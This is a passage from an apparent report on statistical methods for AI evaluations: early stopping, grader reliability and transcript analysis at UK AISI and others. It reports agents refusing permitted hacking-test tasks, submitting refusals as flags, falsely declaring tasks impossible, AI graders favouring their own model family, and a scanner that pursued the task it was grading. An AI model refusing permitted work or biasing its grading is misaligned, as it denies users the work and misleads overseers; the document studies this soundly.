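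Optstop tracks uncertainty at two levels. For a single task, it estimates the success rate from the repeated trials and can skip the remaining ones. For a grouping, usually one AI model on one benchmark, it combines the tasks in a hierarchical model similar to those in HiBayES. Once the estimate for the grouping is precise enough, optstop skips all its remaining trials, including those for tasks the AI model has not yet attempted.

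The precision rule stops testing when the credible interval, from θ_L to θ_U, is narrower than a chosen threshold:

θ_U − θ_L < δ.

The default is a 97% credible interval. A threshold of 0.05 means the estimate is precise to about 2.5 percentage points either way. Evaluators can set different thresholds for tasks and groupings.

A single task rarely reaches such a strict threshold. Under the paper's formula, ten successes in ten trials leave an interval about 25 points wide, and narrowing it to below 5 points takes nearly 60 successes in a row. With ten trials per task and a threshold of 0.05 at both levels, the precision rule can save trials only by ending testing for a whole grouping.

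The stabilisation rule is for estimates that would take too long to reach the threshold. The software fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths (15 by default) and stops if the line is almost flat and the slope is not getting steeper. This can end a test while the interval is still wide, so evaluators need to report the final width. The rule is also less well tested than the precision rule. Pilditch checked it on synthetic data with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default, and reports that the default limit would not have triggered the rule in any of the main tests.

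#### Rare successes

A long run of failures can produce a narrow interval near zero before a rare success occurs. So when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, which makes a 5-point threshold work like a 1-point threshold.

Pilditch tested this on 2,000 simulated trials with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, the software stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the software continued for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

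In that simulation, however, the extra caution applied to any estimate below 10%, while the package's default limit is 1%. The early estimate of 2.7% is above that limit, so a user with the default settings might still have stopped after 120 trials. The safeguard may also miss a rare success on one dangerous task. If an agent solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks, the average for the grouping is far above 1%, and optstop can end the whole test before the agent has attempted the hardest task many times. Putting the hardest tasks in their own grouping would reduce this risk.

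#### Random order

The tasks must run in random order. If a benchmark goes from easy to hard and the software stops a quarter of the way through, the score covers only the easy tasks. Inspect can shuffle the tasks, but evaluators have to turn this on.

### The savings in AISI's tests

Pilditch tested optstop on three types of score at three levels of performance. Eight of the nine tests had 200 questions or writing tasks with ten trials each, and the other had 198. The three pass-or-fail tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on public benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In the other six, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed writing tasks. Limiting its answers to 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens produced low, medium and high scores.

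The software ran in shadow mode, which completes every trial but records where it would have stopped, so the score at that point could be compared directly with the full score from the same run. The table shows the share of planned trials that stopping early would have saved at a threshold of 0.05.

| Type of score | Low performance | Middle | High performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (pass or fail) | 84% | 59% | 77% |
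| Ordinal (ratings from 0 to 10) | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| Continuous | 97% | 93% | 95% |

Continuous scores saved the most because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail. Binary tests saved the least in the middle of the range, where results vary most. The stopped and full scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 points at most.

In a stricter analysis, Pilditch compared the two scores task by task and found them equivalent in six tests. Results for the other three, two of which were binary, were inconclusive. Pilditch then pooled all nine and concluded that stopping had a negligible effect overall. But the estimates from the continuous tests were so precise that each counted for roughly 10 to 25 times as much as the low or middle binary test. The pooled result therefore relies heavily on continuous writing scores, whereas most agent tests are pass or fail.

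The savings also depended on task order. In the middle ordinal test, stopping early saved 57% of trials in the original order but about 96% when Pilditch replayed the data in shuffled orders. Results for binary and continuous scores changed much less.

In four of the nine tests, the software would have stopped before the model had attempted every task. The shortest run covered 54 of 200 tasks. An earlier ICML abstract of *Knowing When to Stop* said that the method preserves full benchmark coverage and called the 200-task design "representative". The August version more accurately describes every task as eligible for testing and calls the design "illustrative".

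### Five costly trials per task

None of these tests involved agents. The closest comparison is a smaller experiment with 100 questions and five trials each. At the same threshold of 0.05, optstop saved 52% and 46% of trials on that experiment's two binary benchmarks. The models answered over 90% of those questions correctly, and success rates that high are easier to estimate than an agent's 40% or 50%.

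A typical agent test might save no trials at this threshold. If a test had 71 tasks with five trials each, and the agent's chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, the 97% interval would still be about 8 points wide after all 355 trials, so the precision rule would never apply. A looser threshold, or an agent with more consistent results, would save some trials.

AISI acknowledges in *Optimal stopping*, its announcement of the optstop tool, that leaner tests may save fewer trials, but argues that even a few are worth cutting when each is expensive. That is reasonable, though evaluators often run agent trials in parallel. In one live test of optstop, 12 more trials finished after the stopping point because they were already under way. With hour-long agent trials, these extra runs could offset most of the savings.

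Early stopping can also distort other measures. AISI counts a task towards an agent's reach only if two independent trials solve it, so cutting trials lowers reach even if the average score stays the same. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of Inspect's documentation, suggests a simpler rule that can also distort scores, which is to skip further trials of a task after consistent results. If evaluators stopped after three failures in a row, an agent with a 30% chance of success on each trial would score zero on about a third of tasks (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), compared with about 17% if they ran five trials.

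Evaluators can check this without running new trials, because optstop also works on completed tests. They can replay old agent logs to see how much it would have saved and which successes it would have missed. For now, the evidence supports using optstop on large question sets and spending the money saved on longer agent trials.

### Why checking the results early matters

Stopping when the data look good enough can invalidate ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests. Suppose evaluators compare two equally capable models and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. They will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time if they check at five evenly spaced points, and about 19% of the time if they check at ten.

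Bayesians reply that, for a given prior and statistical model, the posterior depends only on the data and not on why the evaluators stopped. Pilditch relies on this argument for optstop's group-level estimates. The argument is correct, but it does not guarantee that 97% of the intervals will contain the true rate. The precision rule is less risky than stopping at a significant difference, because testing doesn't continue until a particular result appears. Some bias remains in binary tests, since an unlucky run of failures makes the interval narrower and can end the test sooner.

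Pilditch states that the method guarantees the width of an interval, but not how often the interval contains the true value. In a simulation with known success rates, 94% credible intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. The simulation used fixed numbers of trials, so a stopping rule cannot explain the shortfall.

NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy probably explains why the software's intervals were too narrow. They describe the average success rate on the sampled tasks, but Pilditch checked them against the average for the whole population of tasks. In the simulation, differences between tasks doubled the variance of the estimate, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of √2. A 94% interval that narrow should contain the population average about 82% of the time.

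The same problem affects tests that stop early. If optstop ends a test after 54 of 200 tasks, its interval leaves out most of the uncertainty about the other 146.

#### Group sequential testing

A different solution is group sequential testing, which clinical trials have long used and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied to AI models. Evaluators fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter standard than usual at every check. With five checks, the Pocock version requires a difference of about 2.41 standard errors each time instead of 1.96, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

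Arviv and colleagues tried this on results from 206 models that process both images and text. Stopping once the 95% interval narrowed to 2.5 points either way saved 80% of the evaluation cost. Optstop, whose main tests used the same target width, saved an average of 81%. Across 1,000 pairs of models, the method distinguished 76%, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions.

The method also lets evaluators stop once a score is clearly above or below a threshold, which suits a government that needs to know only whether a model has passed a danger level. In one example, discarding models that were clearly below 60 points cut the total number of questions from 50% to 30% of the full benchmark.

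Group sequential testing gives a clearer guarantee than optstop but fits agent tests poorly, because it assumes independent results and enough data for a normal approximation. Arviv and colleagues started with 600 questions and added 100 at a time, while the agent test above has only 355 trials, many of them repeats of the same task.

Evaluators who do not want to decide in advance when to check their results can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid however often they check. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define a 95% sequence as one with at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true value. They also tested rules for choosing the most informative questions, but random selection sometimes worked better.

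### NIST's draft guidance and agent reliability

CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the voluntary guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI.

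*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, says the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft attributes uncertainty to randomness in a model's answers and to the choice of questions from a wider set. It also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt wording and the test environment. Evaluators should document their settings, qualify their claims, and consider reporting results for individual questions alongside the average. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

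The Princeton researchers supported much of this but argued that the draft concentrates on capability and neglects reliability. They proposed measuring four aspects of reliability, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) derived from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Aspect | What it covers | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results stay the same under identical conditions | Run each task five times |
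| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Rephrase instructions, alter data formats, simulate faults |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Ask for its confidence and compare |
| Safety | How harmful the failures are | Check transcripts against rules and rate each violation |

The researchers wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement and asked for reports to show how much results vary on each task. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because its users can keep it away from those tasks. The researchers also noted that the draft did not cover agents' confidence in their own answers.

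The Princeton researchers studied 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. AISI's finding that newer models repeat their successes more often is more favourable, but the two studies measured different things, since AISI's figure covers only consistency on tasks that a model can solve. The Princeton researchers called their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also found that wrong answer keys can distort reliability scores, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

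Five runs per task can show how consistent an agent is across a benchmark, but they give little information about any one task, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a task will pass all five runs about a third of the time. Testing robustness adds to the cost. Running each task five times under the original conditions and five times under each of three variations takes 20 trials per task, or about $14,200 for 71 tasks at $10 a trial.

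Optstop was not designed for this kind of test. It has extra safeguards for rare successes but not for rare failures, because Pilditch considers rare failures less important for measuring capability. For an agent that works unsupervised, one failure in a hundred trials may be the most important result. Evaluators who want to measure reliability would need to add the same safeguards for success rates above 99%.

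As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. In July, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial draft. For agent reliability, the guidance refers readers to several works, including the NIST draft and the Princeton paper used to criticise the draft.

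## Measuring the errors of AI graders

Running more trials does not correct errors that the grader makes repeatedly. A computer can check a flag or a multiple-choice answer, but governments also want to test whether AI models can explain how to plan or fix an experiment. These explanations have no single correct wording. AISI uses AI graders for many of these answers and has published several ways to measure the graders' mistakes.

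### Grading open-ended answers

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe AISI's practice in 2024. AISI relied more on questions that took about 100 to 400 words to answer than on multiple-choice questions, because written answers are closer to how people use chatbots and because a model can often find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. Having experts grade every answer would have been too slow and expensive.

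For each question, AISI wrote guidance on what made an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. It then usually ran two or three rounds in which people or AI models answered the questions, and revised the wording when the answers were hard to grade. For example, if the guidance required two items from a list of five, the question had to ask for two.

The grader's prompt described each answer as the work of a scientist and told the grader to reason step by step, use only the guidance and accept synonyms. The grader then marked the answer "correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" or "no answer", and had to choose "no answer" if unsure whether the answer was a refusal. This default could understate a model's ability, because a useful answer with a few warnings might get no credit.

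AISI measured agreement between the grader and human experts with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Finished question sets typically reached 0.75 to 0.90. AISI checked for bias by comparing the share of answers marked correct by experts with the share marked correct by the grader. It found no sign that graders favoured their own answers, although studies with more subjective grading had found that they did.

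For each new AI model, experts typically graded 50 answers per question set. A sample that small could easily miss a bias of 10 percentage points in the AI grader. If the grader and the expert disagree on ten of the 50 answers, the difference between the shares they mark correct has a standard error of about √(0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

### A grader that was too lenient

AISI had more trouble with longer answers. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a test from late 2024 in which AI models wrote instructions for making petunias resistant to a pesticide without spreading the new gene through pollen. The rubric had scores from 0 to 10, and each level included all the requirements of the levels below it. The grader worked upwards until an answer failed a requirement. A score of 5 or more meant the plan was feasible. AISI ran the grader ten times on each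 answer and used the median score.

The grader rated 86% of o1-preview's answers as feasible. Experts regraded a small subset of the test answers it had rated feasible and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. The rubric required an answer to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, but the grader often accepted a generic one. Taking the median of ten gradings could not correct this leniency because most of the gradings shared it.

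The 70% figure covers only answers that the grader had scored at 5 or more, so it is not the grader's overall error rate. Selecting high scores also selects answers that the grader overrated by chance, so even a grader with no average bias would look too generous. Some of the downgraded answers may also have stayed at 5 or above. The experts could not find answers wrongly scored below 5, although Pencharz and colleagues knew that the grader would give a low score to any valid method missing from the rubric. A sample from the whole range of scores would have covered both kinds of error.

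AISI could correct the rubric after finding the problem, but little of that work carried over to tasks in other fields. Even after tuning, the grader occasionally gave credit for information that was not in the answer, and it could not check facts.

### Separating the answer from the grader

In July 2025 AISI proposed a way to study graders and AI models in the same analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out the method, and the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* summarises it for a wider audience. It uses regressions that treat each score as the result of several added effects:

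φ = β₀ + grader + AI model + (grader × AI model).

Here φ is the answer's position on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly, and β₀ is the average position. The grader effect is negative for a strict grader and positive for a lenient one. The AI model effect reflects the quality of that model's answers. The last term, the interaction, is any extra credit a particular grader gives to a particular AI model. If graders favour models from their own family, this term will be positive when the grader and the AI model belong to the same family.

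An ordered logistic regression then converts φ into a score. It divides the continuous scale at a series of cutpoints, c₁, c₂ and so on, and the probability of a score of j or lower is

P(score ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ − cⱼ)).

Suppose there are three grades, with cutpoints at −1 and 1. An answer at φ = 0 has a 27% chance of being graded "incorrect", 46% "partially correct" and 27% "correct". A lenient grader that adds 0.5 to φ changes these to 18%, 44% and 38%.

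The regression estimates the cutpoints from the data, so it does not assume that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. With the cutpoints in the paper's ten-point example, raising φ by 1 adds about 0.65 points to the expected score of a middling answer.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data.

| Possible bias | Simulated data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | 100 answers, each graded by a person and an AI grader | The AI grader gave lower scores |
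| Own family | Two AI models, a person and a grader from each model's family | Each grader tended to favour its own family, but the intervals partly overlapped |
| AI graders as a group | Three people and three AI graders | The AI graders gave lower scores on average |
| Particular questions | Four questions, each answered 25 times by two AI models | Some questions were harder, but no grader clearly treated any of them differently |
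| Length | Pairs of answers from three AI models | The AI grader preferred longer answers |

These results show which patterns the regressions can detect, but not how common or large such biases are in real graders. The comparison of groups uses a hierarchical model, but three graders of each kind would be weak evidence about AI graders in general.

The paper's equivalence test avoids the weakness of the HiBayES rule because it counts two graders as equivalent only if the whole credible interval lies within a narrow range around zero, such as −0.18 to 0.18 on the φ scale. Evaluators should apply this range to the difference between the graders, but the paper suggests applying it to the grader coefficient. That coefficient is half the difference, because the paper codes the AI grader as +1 and the person as −1, so the suggested test allows a difference of up to 0.36.

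### A half-point bias that reverses a ranking

Suppose experts and two AI graders each give a score out of ten to the same answers from models A and B. The first grader is from the same model family as A. It is generally 0.4 points stricter than the experts but adds 0.5 points to A's answers. The second is from an unrelated family and is 0.2 points more lenient than the experts.

| Grader | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
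|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.0 | 6.3 | −0.3 |
| Grader from A's family | 6.1 | 5.9 | +0.2 |
| Unrelated grader | 6.2 | 6.5 | −0.3 |

An evaluator who used only the first grader would conclude that A was better. On A's answers, that grader's strictness and favouritism nearly cancel out, so its average of 6.1 is very close to the experts' 6.0. Validating it on those answers alone would therefore not expose the mistake.

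Having every grader score both models makes the bias visible. A's lead is 0.2 points with the related grader and −0.3 with the experts, and the difference between the two leads is

0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5.

The comparison cancels out general strictness, which affects both models equally, and the real difference in quality between the models, leaving the half point of favouritism. The regression makes the same comparison on the φ scale and adds a credible interval.

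Dubois and colleagues look for favouritism mainly by comparing the interaction terms for one grader's scores of the two AI models. The difference between graders in how far one model leads the other is safer evidence, because it does not depend on how the regression divides a high score between quality and favouritism. The priors influence that division, because the regression has separate terms for the graders, the AI models and all six combinations of the two, which is more terms than six averages can determine.

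Detecting half a point takes a lot of human grading. If the gap between the grader's score and the experts' score varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 50 answers from each model give the difference between leads a standard error of

√(1.5² / 50 + 1.5² / 50) = 0.3.

A bias of 0.5 would be less than two standard errors from zero. With 200 answers from each model, the standard error falls to 0.15, so the same bias would be more than three standard errors from zero.

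Without the experts, the evaluator could not tell which grader was at fault, because the table would look the same if the related grader were fair and the unrelated one marked A down by half a point. The experts can settle this only if their own judgement is sound. If they disliked something about A's style that had no bearing on quality, a fair grader would appear to favour A.

### Longer answers and steady disagreements

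Dubois and colleagues test how length affects graders' choices by having them pick the better of two answers. The log-odds of choosing the first answer depend on which AI models wrote the pair, the grader's general tendency to pick the first answer, and the difference in length multiplied by a slope for that grader. If the slope is 0.5 per 100 tokens, a grader choosing between two otherwise equal answers picks the longer one 62% of the time when it has 100 extra tokens and 82% when it has 300.

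Longer answers can be better, so a positive slope does not prove bias. The paper interprets the AI grader's preference for longer answers as independent of quality, but the regression includes no measure of each answer's quality. Comparing the AI grader's slope with the experts' is more useful, since experts would also give higher scores to longer answers when the added length improved them. If one AI model always writes longer answers than another, the data cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for that model.

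The regression can also explain low agreement. Suppose experts score three answers 5, 6 and 7, and an AI grader scores them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the answers identically, yet Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from squared differences, is zero. Adding two points to each of the grader's scores raises it to 1. In the simulated test with four questions, alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness. A consistent difference like this is easy to correct and does not change a ranking when the same grader scores every model. Reducing random disagreement requires a better rubric or a better grader.

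### Real graders in 2026

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, report how closely real graders agreed. The AISI team asked 14 AI models for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of executives. Two six-level rubrics measured whether a response contained material a criminal could use and whether it went beyond what a web search would find. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha with 94% credible intervals.

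| Comparison | Usable material | Information beyond a web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with experts | 0.72 (0.55–0.85) | 0.79 (0.72–0.84) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with experts | 0.71 (0.55–0.82) | 0.69 (0.55–0.82) |
| Experts with each other | 0.85 (0.69–0.94) | 0.76 (0.62–0.83) |

AISI chose GPT-4.1, although the two graders performed almost equally on the first rubric. On the second, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a good result, but it also shows how noisy the experts' grades were. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts less on the first rubric, so good agreement on one rubric does not guarantee it on another, even for the same responses.

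The study's main result does not account for the grader's errors. Mai and colleagues report that 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2 for usable material, with an interval from 88.3% to 88.7%. The team ran each of 20,088 set-ups five times, which produced about 100,000 responses, and the interval is about as narrow as it would be if every score were independent. But the scores are not independent, because the responses came from only 216 prompts and one grader scored them all.

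Grading errors matter most for the rare dangerous responses. Only 5.6% of responses scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. If the grader wrongly gave a 4 to 2% of the harmless responses, these errors would make up about a third of the high scores. The team analysed the scores with an ordered logistic regression, but with only one grader they could not separate an AI model's helpfulness from the grader's bias towards it.

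*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at AISI, CAISI and other organisations, recommends measuring graders' length and family bias in each new dataset, because both vary between datasets. Evaluators should also validate the whole set-up again whenever they change the grader model, since a new model may respond differently to the same rubric. Human raters should not see the grader's scores, and the sample they rate should include examples of every grade. Asking the grader to quote the passage that supports its score reduces credit for invented content.

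*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which introduces software for generating tests of AI graders, finds that evaluators rarely measure the graders' reliability systematically or report it with their results. The main reason to use AI graders is that they save time and money. RAND, an American research organisation, found that its best grader with a single rubric did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, while taking several orders of magnitude less time and money.

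Evaluators can also use a small set of human scores to correct a large set of automatic ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a technique called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is

corrected average = grader's average on all answers + average of (human score − grader's score) on a random sample.

Suppose an AI grader gives 2,000 answers an average score of 6.1, and experts regrade 100 of them and score them 0.4 points lower on average. The corrected average is 5.7. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 and the differences between expert and AI scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the corrected average is about 0.16, compared with 0.25 using the 100 expert scores alone.

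The correction works only for answers like those in the human-scored sample. Each AI model needs its own sample, because a single correction for all models would not remove the grader's favouritism towards one of them. Human scores for older models may not help with newer ones. Pencharz and colleagues found that flaws in a rubric tend to emerge as new models write more detailed answers than its writers expected.

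## Reading transcripts to find out why agents failed

A scorer records the same zero whether an agent lacked the skill, refused the task or was missing a tool. Transcripts usually reveal more, but few teams can read thousands of them. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarises the institute's October 2025 study of 6,390 transcripts from its hacking tests.

### The study of 6,390 transcripts

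Nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025, attempted each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ten times. UK AISI kept the models anonymous and numbered them from oldest to newest, A1 to A4 for one developer and B1 to B5 for the other. All ran in a ReAct scaffold with the same tools and token budget as in the encrypted-note example. If a model's message contained no tool call, the scaffold prompted it to continue. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

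The researchers first read a sample of failed trials from ten tasks. They then used a program to count features such as message length and tool calls. Finally, they searched for telltale phrases and had GPT-4.1 label the models' messages. Each labelling prompt had GPT-4.1 check a message for one statement, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided", or an equivalent. The researchers gave it one message at a time, because labelling whole transcripts had proved less reliable, and left out tool calls and hidden reasoning.

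The researchers labelled only a subset of the transcripts. They spot-checked both positive and negative labels but published no error rate. Checking 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that price, checking all 6,390 for ten statements would have cost about £21,000.

### Refusals, resignations and unused tools

B4 had the most serious problem. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, the tool rejected it as a wrong answer, and B4 refused again. In 710 trials, B4 called that tool 60,000 times.

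How much refusals lower a score depends on whether they are scattered across trials or concentrated on certain tasks. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task whenever it tries has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten trials. If it refuses 30% of trials at random, that chance falls only to 91%. But if it refuses every trial on 30% of the tasks, all of those tasks count as unsolved, however skilled the model is. B4 may have been closer to the second pattern. AISI plotted one attempt at each of ten tasks that no model solved, and B4 hardly used the command line or Python in seven of those attempts.

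B5 refused less often. A phrase search found refusals in 10% of its transcripts and usage-policy warnings in 31%. AISI's summary, however, attributes the refusals and the warnings to two different agents. B5 still solved 55% of the tasks, so its real ability may have been higher.

An evaluator who relied only on GPT-4.1's labels would have missed this problem, because they almost never marked B5's messages as refusals. The two results are compatible because the phrase search counted a transcript if the phrase appeared even once, while the labels measured the share of messages affected and covered only ten unsolved and ten solved tasks.

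Other models gave up more gradually. They declared the task impossible, asked for help from a user who did not exist, or wrote instructions for someone else to follow. On unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained such statements. Messages from A1, B2 and B3 also grew longer as a trial went on, while tool calls became rarer. A better prompt might have kept these models working. But a model may also give up because it has nothing left to try, in which case giving up is a result of the failure rather than its cause.

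AISI had told the models to call a tool in every turn, but B1, B2 and B3 did so in fewer than 75% of their messages, and two agents were below 50%. Each message without a tool call used tokens and triggered another prompt to continue, which cluttered the context window. The tools seem to have worked, since AISI found very few errors in how the software parsed tool calls. A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". If more reasoning would have helped, their scores were also too low.

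| Model | Distinctive behaviour in failed trials |
|---|---|
| A1 | Insisted that it had tried everything, sometimes in emotional language (one message began "My dearest friend") |
| A4 | Switched back and forth between approaches |
| B1 | Repeated the same comments and tool calls |
| B2, B3 | Became wordy and incoherent, and needed frequent prompts to continue |
| B4 | Submitted refusals as flags |
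| B5 | Refused some tasks and triggered policy warnings |

The study does not show how much any of these problems lowered the scores, because AISI did not fix them and run the tests again.

### Excluding, counting or repeating a faulty trial

Evaluators who find a fault must decide what to do with the affected trials. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 trials, and the transcripts show that a broken decompiler caused 10 of the 50 failures.

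| Treatment of the ten trials | Successes / trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50/100 | 50% |
| Exclude them | 50/90 | 56% |
| Repair the tool and run them again: two succeed | 52/100 | 52% |
| Repair the tool and run them again: nine succeed | 59/100 | 59% |

Excluding the ten trials assumes that, with a working decompiler, the agent would have succeeded in them as often as in the other 90. That is doubtful if agents need the decompiler mostly for hard tasks. If the agent would have solved only two of the ten, excluding them overstates its success rate by almost four percentage points.

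Looking for broken tools only among the failures adds another bias. Suppose the decompiler also broke in five trials where the agent still succeeded. Excluding all 15 affected trials leaves 45 successes in 85, or 53%, while excluding only the 10 failures among them gives 56%. Repeating only the failed trials creates the same bias, because the agent gets a second chance only where it failed.

Repairing the tool and repeating every affected trial is usually the best way to measure what a model can do. Counting the failures makes sense when testing how well the agent copes with unreliable software. If an older model scored 53%, this choice could determine whether the new one looks better or worse. A report therefore needs to give the number of affected trials and the rule for handling them. Evaluators should ideally choose that rule before they see the scores.

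In *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), Transluce, which makes software for analysing transcripts, reports that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 points below the older GPT-5 Codex on a set of command-line tasks. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its trials, against 29% for the older one, and the prompt never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one led by 7 points.

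This doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 Codex was more capable. Leaving out tasks with time-outs probably removes many of the longest ones, and slowness is a weakness if users need quick results. Repeating the test with a longer limit would give a clearer answer.

### Inspect Scout

To make such studies routine, AISI worked with the software developer Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that the American centre helped shape its features. In February 2026, UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* outlined a method in seven steps. Dubois and colleagues apply it to a Cybench test with unexpectedly low scores:

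1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether it could trust the scores.
2. Organise the transcripts in a database. The team removed incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Read some of them. Trials that nearly reached a limit and suspiciously short successes are good places to start. The team found agents that called parts of the task "too dangerous", but a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught only some of the refusals.
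4. Turn the broad question into one about something observable, in this case whether refusals had caused the failures.
5. Build a scanner, a program that looks for a pattern in transcripts. Some scanners match text, such as "command not found", and others ask a language model. This one sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial, indirect and critical. It read whole transcripts, because a model may refuse at first and comply later. An early version sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it.
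6. Compare the scanner's labels with human ones.
7. Use the results, for example to repeat trials with refusals or to test statistically whether refusals predict failure.

The second step involves a choice like the one about the decompiler. If runs crash more often on long tasks, removing incomplete runs lowers the share of long tasks counted in the score.

In the sixth step, the scanner chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 transcripts. Its F1 score for detecting whether the agent had refused at all was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the scanner flags, and a perfect score is 1. However, the labels came from the researcher who built the scanner. The team also reworded the definition of indirect refusal after reviewing the results, then compared the scanner with the same validation set again. That resembles tuning and testing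 an agent on the same tasks, so the comparison probably overstates the final version's accuracy. The account also names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind the scanner.

A scanner's high accuracy can be misleading when the behaviour it looks for is rare. If 1% of transcripts contain a refusal, and the scanner flags all of those and 1% of the others, about half of its flags are false.

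Inspect Scout can run scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel and ask the reviewing model to cite the messages behind each label. It works with transcripts from Inspect and several other programs, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. One of UK AISI's examples checks whether a badly configured environment prevented the agent from completing its task. CAISI used a similar system to look for cheating because it had too many transcripts to read by hand. People still have to choose the question, read a sample, define the categories and label the examples used for checking.

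### Transect

Evaluators can use Inspect Scout to ask one question about thousands of transcripts. Transect, which AISI released on 7 October 2026, is mainly for following what happened in a single very long run. It imports a transcript, selects the trials to analyse, scans them, stores the results in tables and produces an interactive report (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). By default, it selects the earliest successful trial, so anyone investigating failures needs to change that setting.

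Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use, messages from human operators and the points at which the scaffold summarised the conversation. Others use a language model to label the agent's activity with categories the evaluator supplies. The report puts these facts and labels on one timeline, and reviewers can follow a label back to the passage it describes.

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on an agent that had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, launched 79 sub-agents and generated about 13 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 also classified each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for 82% of them. Only two outputs were labelled mainly as forming a hypothesis. Drafting and reviewing the manuscript used about three-quarters of the tokens, while developing solutions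 used about 22,000.

The agent may have had few ideas. It may also have been held back by work on permissions and tools, which took up a long stretch at the start of the run and often required help from a human operator. Other possible explanations are that the agent preferred practical work and writing, that the scaffold supported scientific work poorly, or that some of the agent's thinking is missing from the transcript. Transect cannot distinguish between these explanations. Evaluators could test whether the setup work was responsible by giving the agent working permissions from the start and comparing several new runs with the old ones.

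### Labels, claims and causes

The labelling could also explain the missing hypotheses. Each output received only one main label, so a hypothesis that appeared briefly during debugging would count as debugging. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as only weak evidence that a behaviour did not occur. Agreement between repeated labels does not solve this, and Transect even shows a warning when average agreement exceeds 95%. The demonstration had no independent labels from human experts for comparison.

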